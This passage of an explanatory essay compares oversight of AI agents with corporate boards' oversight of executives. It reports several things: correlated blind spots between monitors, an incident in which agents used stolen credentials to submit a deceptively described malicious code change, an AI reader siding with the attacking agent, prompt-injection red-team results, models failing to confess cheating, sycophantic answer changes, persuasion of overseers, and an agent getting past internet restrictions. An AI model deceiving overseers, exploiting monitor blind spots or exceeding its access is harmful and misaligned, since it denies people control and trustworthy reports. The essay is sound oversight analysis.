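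### Different owners, same mistakes

Adding a second monitor helps most if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10 percent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1 percent. If they always miss the same actions, the second adds nothing. Correlated errors are mistakes that two systems tend to make on the same cases. If m is the share each monitor misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

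share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each monitor misses 10 percent of dangerous actions (m) and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, 5.5 percent of dangerous actions get past both monitors, compared with 1 percent if their errors were unrelated.

Anthropic's experiment gives an example of this with a person and a monitor. The monitor let through 116 dangerous commands. The testers would have stopped about 16 of these if their mistakes had been unrelated to the monitor's, but they stopped only six. Some commands were probably hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89 percent with the monitor alone to 89.6 percent. The gain was small mainly because the testers had a low success rate, but the correlation between their mistakes and the monitor's made it smaller still.

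Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this kind of overlap between language models. Their measure corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64 percent and choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3 percent, so they should agree on about 65 percent. If they actually agree on 90 percent, their similarity is about 0.71. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives each answer.

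The study found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for differences in ability. A monitor may therefore be most lenient towards an agent that shares its blind spots.

Using a monitor from a different supplier may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Both studies rely largely on older models answering questions with known answers, so they don't measure how often two monitors would miss the same action by an agent.

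METR's investigation shows the same problem in practice. METR doesn't belong to OpenAI and took no payment from it. But its three investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack. The AI readers made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

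More worryingly, Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The agent that read the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked another reader to check, and that reader suggested the first account might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, because other agents on the message board had approved it. METR saw no specific sign that Sol was lying, but couldn't rule it out.

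So separate ownership let METR publish unwelcome conclusions, but it didn't give METR's readers different blind spots. A deployer can make its monitor more independent by giving it different information, as when the accountant rang the supplier instead of rereading the agent's summary. It can also use a different method, such as a fixed rule that compares account numbers. To find out whether a second monitor is worth paying for, the deployer should plant dangerous actions and count how many of the first monitor's misses the second one catches. A monitor may recognise the planted actions as a test, which would make the count less accurate, but the count would still be more informative than the two monitors' separate success rates.

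### Developers that check themselves

Monitors that make different errors are still not enough if the developer decides which results to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both tested monitors they had built for their own agents, and Anthropic used an AI model to grade one of its comparisons. Even if the developer is honest, it can choose the test cases, the threshold for serious harm and when to stop looking. Hermalin and Weisbach's model describes a similar weakness in boards when the chief executive influences the choice of directors.

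Paying an outsider to run the test solves only part of this problem. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try to trick its agents with malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material. With the monitor running, none of the 720 attempts against each of the three Claude models succeeded, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's Sol with its own monitor. But only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without the monitor, so the models' own resistance explains most of the result. The 720 attempts were also 72 scenarios run ten times each. If repeats of a scenario always turn out alike, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 4 percent on each Claude model's true rate of successful attacks, compared with about 0.4 percent if every attempt was independent.

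Anthropic got more useful criticism from Apollo Research, which attacked the monitor and suggested improvements. Apollo then tested the improved version with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Because Apollo had withheld some of the attacks, Anthropic could not easily improve the score by fixing only the examples it knew about.

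### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can learn much more if the developer gives them access. OpenAI first invited METR for two days and gave it about 285 transcripts. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and provided a broader set of 1,196. An evaluator limited to reading a finished report couldn't have asked for the missing material.

But OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation. It limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded its handling of the incident and its plans to prevent another. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any omission that matters to its conclusions.

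METR says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor who hopes to work with a client again has a similar problem, even without a fee. METR did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to do the work.

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for these restrictions. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, required by law if companies won't agree to it. METR wants independent investigators to look for the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour,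 and to assess whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to have outside evaluators embedded in their companies. Embedding evaluators could remove one of the delays in the Hugging Face case, where METR's investigators arrived on 29 July, more than a month after the first alert about the test agents. An evaluator already working at OpenAI on 27 June could have questioned the decision to let the test continue. But she would have needed to receive the alert and have access to someone with the power to stop the test. If OpenAI could have kept the alert from her, or ended her contract for objecting,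 she would have been in little better position than the on-call staff.

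## What changes without face-to-face questioning and personal sanctions

Investigators at a company can interview the people involved in an incident, who know they may lose their jobs if they answer badly. Similarly, a director can ask the chief executive to explain an odd figure in person, and the board can dismiss him if it stops believing him. An AI agent has no facial expressions to observe and can't be threatened with the loss of a career. How much this difference matters depends on how much in-person questioning and the threat of dismissal help boards.

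### What directors learn by asking

Board meetings are private, so most researchers have to guess at what happens in them. For *What do boards really do?* (2013), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read a year of minutes supplied by each of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Management presented the board with a single option on 99 percent of the issues. The boards disagreed with the chief executive 2.5 percent of the time and asked for more information or a later update on 8 percent of issues. Still, in 63 percent of meetings they did at least one of these things or took some initiative of their own.

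The 2.5 percent is close to the 3 percent of permission requests that Claude Code users turn down, and it is just as hard to interpret. Directors may agree because the proposals are good or because they aren't paying attention. A chief executive may also drop a plan he expects the board to reject, and that plan would not appear in the minutes.

In an earlier version of the study, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) report that the chief executive attended virtually every meeting of the board and its committees, so directors rarely discussed his work without him in the room. Ministers appointed these directors, who earned at most $350 a meeting and may have pushed less hard than directors of a listed company would. But the researchers found similar habits in interview studies of boards, most of them American. The minutes also leave out anything directors asked over the telephone.

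When a director does ask a hard question, she has to judge whether the answer is honest. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, since usually half the statements were lies. They recognised 61 percent of the true statements and 47 percent of the lies.

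These rates are even less useful where lies are rare. Suppose an executive makes 1,000 statements to the board and 50 are lies. A director with average skill would spot about 24 of the lies, but she would also disbelieve about 370 true statements. Only 6 percent of her suspicions would be right, compared with 5 percent if she had picked statements at random.

Professional experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Experts such as police officers, judges and auditors did no better than other people when researchers gave both groups the same statements. Bond and DePaulo later looked at individual scores instead of averages. The best was about 75 percent, no higher than the best score guessing would have produced, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*.

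An overseer who can only exchange text with an agent gives up very little. In Bond and DePaulo's data, people who read transcripts distinguished lies from truths about as well as people who saw and heard the speaker. People who watched a silent video did worst, with accuracy barely above 50 percent. Taking part in the conversation may even be a disadvantage, because participants judged their partners more truthful than onlookers did and weren't significantly better at telling lies from truths.

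Most of these experiments involved brief encounters between strangers, whereas a director may have known the chief executive for ten years. Familiarity helps a little. Judges who had already seen the speaker were right about 56 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent for other judges in the same experiments. Directors can also check an answer against documents, and questions are probably useful mainly because they get the executive to commit to a claim that somebody can check.

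Questions may also be more useful when they are unexpected. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested whether people detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give few reliable ones. It attributes the poor results mainly to the lack of signs, and suggests that questioners will gain more by making liars behave differently than by learning what to watch for. This fits Bond and DePaulo's finding that lies were somewhat easier to detect when the speaker hadn't had time to prepare.

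Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, used software to analyse the calls in which executives discuss quarterly results with investors. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to correct those results and there were signs of serious accounting problems. Their models, which used counts of different kinds of words, beat a random guess by 6 to 16 percent. Chief executives on deceptive calls used extremely positive words more often and anxious words less often, and referred less to shareholder value. Investor relations consultants told the researchers that executives sometimes rehearse answers to likely questions, which makes deception harder to detect. The method can also learn only from deception that was later discovered, and it assumes that the executives knew the figures were wrong.

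### Why a friendly board may hear more

A tougher questioner can end up with less information. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) begin with the board's two roles, advising the chief executive and monitoring him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board can also monitor him more closely. An independent board is a stricter monitor, so he may tell it less.

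A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let A be the value of the board's advice to the chief executive, B what he loses if the board overrules him, and p the chance that a fully informed board does so. He shares his information if:

A > p × B

If A is 4 and B is 10, the chief executive will share his information with any board whose p is below 0.4. A friendly board with a p of 0.3 gets the information and overrules him three times in ten. A strict board with a p of 0.6 would overrule him twice as often if it had the information, but he doesn't share it. Shareholders would do best with the strictest board that he would still inform. In Ferreira and Li's model, the chief executive can get private advice from an AI system, which amounts to lowering A. If A fell to 2, he would share information only with boards whose p was below 0.2.

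The theory depends on how much chief executives want their boards' advice, and the Israeli minutes suggest that they get little of it in meetings. About two-thirds of the issues were supervisory, and boards took an initiative on only 8.1 percent. But directors may give their best advice in informal conversations, which the minutes don't record.

Some critics think friendliness is the purpose of a board. Resnick (2026), in *The Independence Illusion*, claims that the law demands a kind of independence that boards can't supply, because directors rarely get their seats without management's approval and tend to belong to the same social circles. One of his examples is the payments company Block, whose board approved paying $300 million for a struggling music service owned by a friend of Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey. A court called the purchase a terrible business decision but dismissed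 the shareholders' suit, because friendship alone doesn't disqualify a director. Resnick concludes that boards are "designed for calibrated partiality, not neutrality". In a shorter version on the website of ECGI, a corporate governance institute, he writes that socially connected directors work through trust and cohesion.

Resnick argues from court cases, which can't establish how such directors usually behave. He also treats trust mainly as a source of bias, whereas in Adams and Ferreira's model a trusted board learns things that a stricter one doesn't. His main subject is a proposal to appoint AI systems as directors. He thinks they would be more independent because they have no friends in the boardroom, and people can test and correct an algorithm but not a friendship. But an AI director might favour an AI agent, as Goel and colleagues' AI judges favoured models like themselves.

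An overseer has less need to be friendly to an AI agent than a board does to an executive, because the scaffold logs the agent's requests anyway. But training that penalises a model for revealing its reasoning can make it reveal less, much as a strict board can make an executive reveal less. The training makes revealing text less likely whether or not the model fears the penalty.

Adams and Ferreira's theory fits the people around the agent better than the agent itself. METR worries that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders, much as a director worries that a harsh question might end the conversation. Likewise, a manager who chose the invoice agent may say little about its odd behaviour to a reviewer known for shutting projects down. The deployer can make the reviewer less dependent on the manager by having the reviewer take the logs directly from the scaffold.

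### Asking an agent to explain itself

An overseer can question an AI agent for as long as she likes. It doesn't get tired or offended, and she needn't worry about looking ignorant, as a new director might in front of a chief executive. But she still has to check whether its answers are true. AISI found that models that had cheated didn't reliably admit it when asked.

An agent can also be wrong about itself without hiding anything. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced its internal computation. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations but had learned a different way to do it.

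Another Anthropic study, Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), tested whether models can ever report their internal states correctly. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the thought and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Some self-reports therefore reflect the model's actual internal state, but an overseer who has only the report can't tell which ones.

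The way a manager asks may also change the answer. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues put mathematical and medical questions to three leading models of the time and then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers in about 58 percent of cases, usually to a correct one, but in about 15 percent of all cases they changed to a wrong one. The rate may well be different in newer models. Still, if a manager says "I suppose the supplier sent this twice", the agent may simply agree with her. Executives flatter their boards too, but a director can't easily measure how much.

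With an agent, she can measure it by questioning copies separately. Suppose the agent paid a $6,200 repair bill twice:

1. The manager saves the text of the whole run and starts 40 copies of the model from it. No copy sees another's answers.
2. She asks ten of them an open question: why are there two payments?
3. She tells another 15 that she suspects a duplicate bill, and the last 15 that she suspects a fault in the payment software. Then she asks them the same question.
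4. She checks every factual claim in the answers against the log.

If most of the copies agree with whatever the manager suggested, she should ignore their explanations and look for the cause herself. If all 40 give the same cause, she has a better lead, but their answers aren't independent. Police question suspects separately because two people who each invent a story will rarely invent the same one. Copies of one model might well invent the same story, since they share the same habits of explanation. The manager should therefore test the explanation with a rerun. If the copies say a duplicate bill caused the second payment, she can remove that bill from the saved text and see whether the second payment disappears.

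An accountant who made a payment might remember something that was never recorded in the file. The model works from the saved text, so a copy with the same weights and text at least has as much information as the original.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. The model first gives its answer, then writes a separate confession, which OpenAI rewards solely for honesty.

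According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, in a quarter of GPT-5's training exercises, the model carried out a task and then reported whether it had complied with OpenAI's policy. A separate AI judge scored the report's accuracy. An honest report of a violation received the same reward as an honest report of good conduct, and the report did not affect the reward for the answer itself.

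In terms of Adams and Ferreira's model, OpenAI tried to set B to zero, so that the AI would lose nothing by confessing. A board can't credibly offer an executive the same terms, because directors who learned of a fraud and did nothing would be ignoring a red flag, one of the two ways to fail the *Caremark* test, and the executive knows that. A developer can fix the problem without punishing the confession, for example by repairing the exercise that rewarded the shortcut.

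OpenAI ran the trained model through tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. That percentage is of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, it would have failed to confess more than a fifth of its misbehaviour.

The method relies on the truth being the easiest way to earn the reward. That seems plausible when the model has plainly broken a rule, because a false report would have to fool the judge. It seems less plausible when the judge can't tell what happened, since a convincing story would score as well as an accurate one. The experiments were also fairly small, and eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* raises the possibility that more powerful models could learn to act honest in confessions while still gaming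 the system. A model also can't confess a mistake it doesn't recognise. If the invoice agent misread a digit, it will probably report in good faith that it followed its instructions.

Confessions are therefore most useful as leads. If the agent reports that it guessed a tax rate, the accountant can look up the rate in a minute. If it reports nothing, she should still check as many bills as she would if the agent never made such reports.

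### When the answers win the overseer over

Questioning an agent also gives it a chance to influence the questioner. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change strangers' opinions in 18,978 written conversations. In the main task, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again.

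The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap slightly, but the debaters' improvement could have been due to chance.

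The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false, which is consistent with Bond and DePaulo's results.

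Participants lose no money by changing an opinion, so the researchers also tested whether persuasion could increase donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But that decline comes too late to help an overseer who approves a payment as soon as the conversation ends.

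There are reasons to expect a smaller effect on overseers. The researchers told their systems to persuade, and an invoice agent gets no such instruction. The AI's advantage was also smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, and an overseer has a log to consult. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that an AI system with the wrong aims could sway the people auditing it, but they didn't test it.

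The experiment suggests a simple precaution, which is to limit how much the agent can say. If the overseer needs two minutes to check each claim, 37 claims will take her 74 minutes and 12 will take 24. A limit wouldn't make the agent harmless, since the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater. The overseer could also leave the decision to a colleague who hasn't talked to the agent. Bond and DePaulo's onlookers were less trusting than the people in the conversation, and the same may be true when the other party is an AI.

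### Dismissing an executive and withdrawing a model

Sanctions allow a board to do fairly little checking. Suppose a chief executive could gain $1 million by hiding a loss and has a 5 percent chance of getting caught. If he cares only about money, the threat deters him if getting caught would cost him more than $20 million, because 5 percent of $20 million is $1 million. His career, his shares and his good name may be worth that much to him.

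Kolt doubts that penalties would work on AI agents. If an agent doesn't care about any penalty, its overseer can't make up for rare checks with a harsh one. More frequent checks won't deter the agent either, though they will help her stop it sooner. She has to depend on what the developer trained into the model and on limits that block forbidden actions.

Boards rarely use their strongest sanction, firing the chief executive. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Lucian Taylor (2010) put the rate of forced departures at about 2 percent a year. His model explains this low rate only if the average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. He attributes most of that amount to chief executives' entrenchment and only a small part to real costs.

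The 2 percent figure may understate chief executives' risk of being forced out. In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2021) estimated that 38 to 55 percent of all departures, whether or not anyone called them forced, would not have happened if the company had done well. In at least two cases, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach could see from the Israeli minutes that the board had clearly forced out the chief executive, although no public record would have revealed it. Eleven companies are too few to estimate a rate, but two cases in a year of minutes from each suggest that boards often force out chief executives quietly.

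A developer can instead change the model and undo the change if it goes wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Within days, OpenAI restored the previous version. A board can't similarly reverse the way success has changed its chief executive.

A deployer usually can't retrain the model, so its strongest sanction is to stop using it. Suppose the invoice agent's mistakes cost $20,000 a month, and replacing it would cost $300,000 in new software, testing and temporary staff. The replacement would take 15 months to pay for itself, so a manager with a yearly budget might well keep the agent despite its mistakes. The $300,000 is a real cost to the company, unlike much of the $200 million in Taylor's model, and it grows as the people who used to do the work leave.

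Dependence can even force a board to reverse a dismissal. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest sanction and removed Sam Altman as chief executive because, it said, he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days, the company had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. They had the legal power to dismiss him, but they couldn't run the company without the people who wanted him back.

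Users can organise a protest against the removal of an AI model, even though the model itself can't. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to the older model and complained. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and didn't retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. Employees are unlikely to become as attached to an agent that processes invoices, but they may object just as strongly to losing it if it does their most tedious work.

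In September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India, this followed an incident in which an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. When a board suspends a chief executive, his deputies can still run the company, but a pause like this one stops every copy of a model that it covers. OpenAI imposed the pause on itself and said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. For outsiders, this is like a chief executive choosing to go on leave and deciding for himself when to return.
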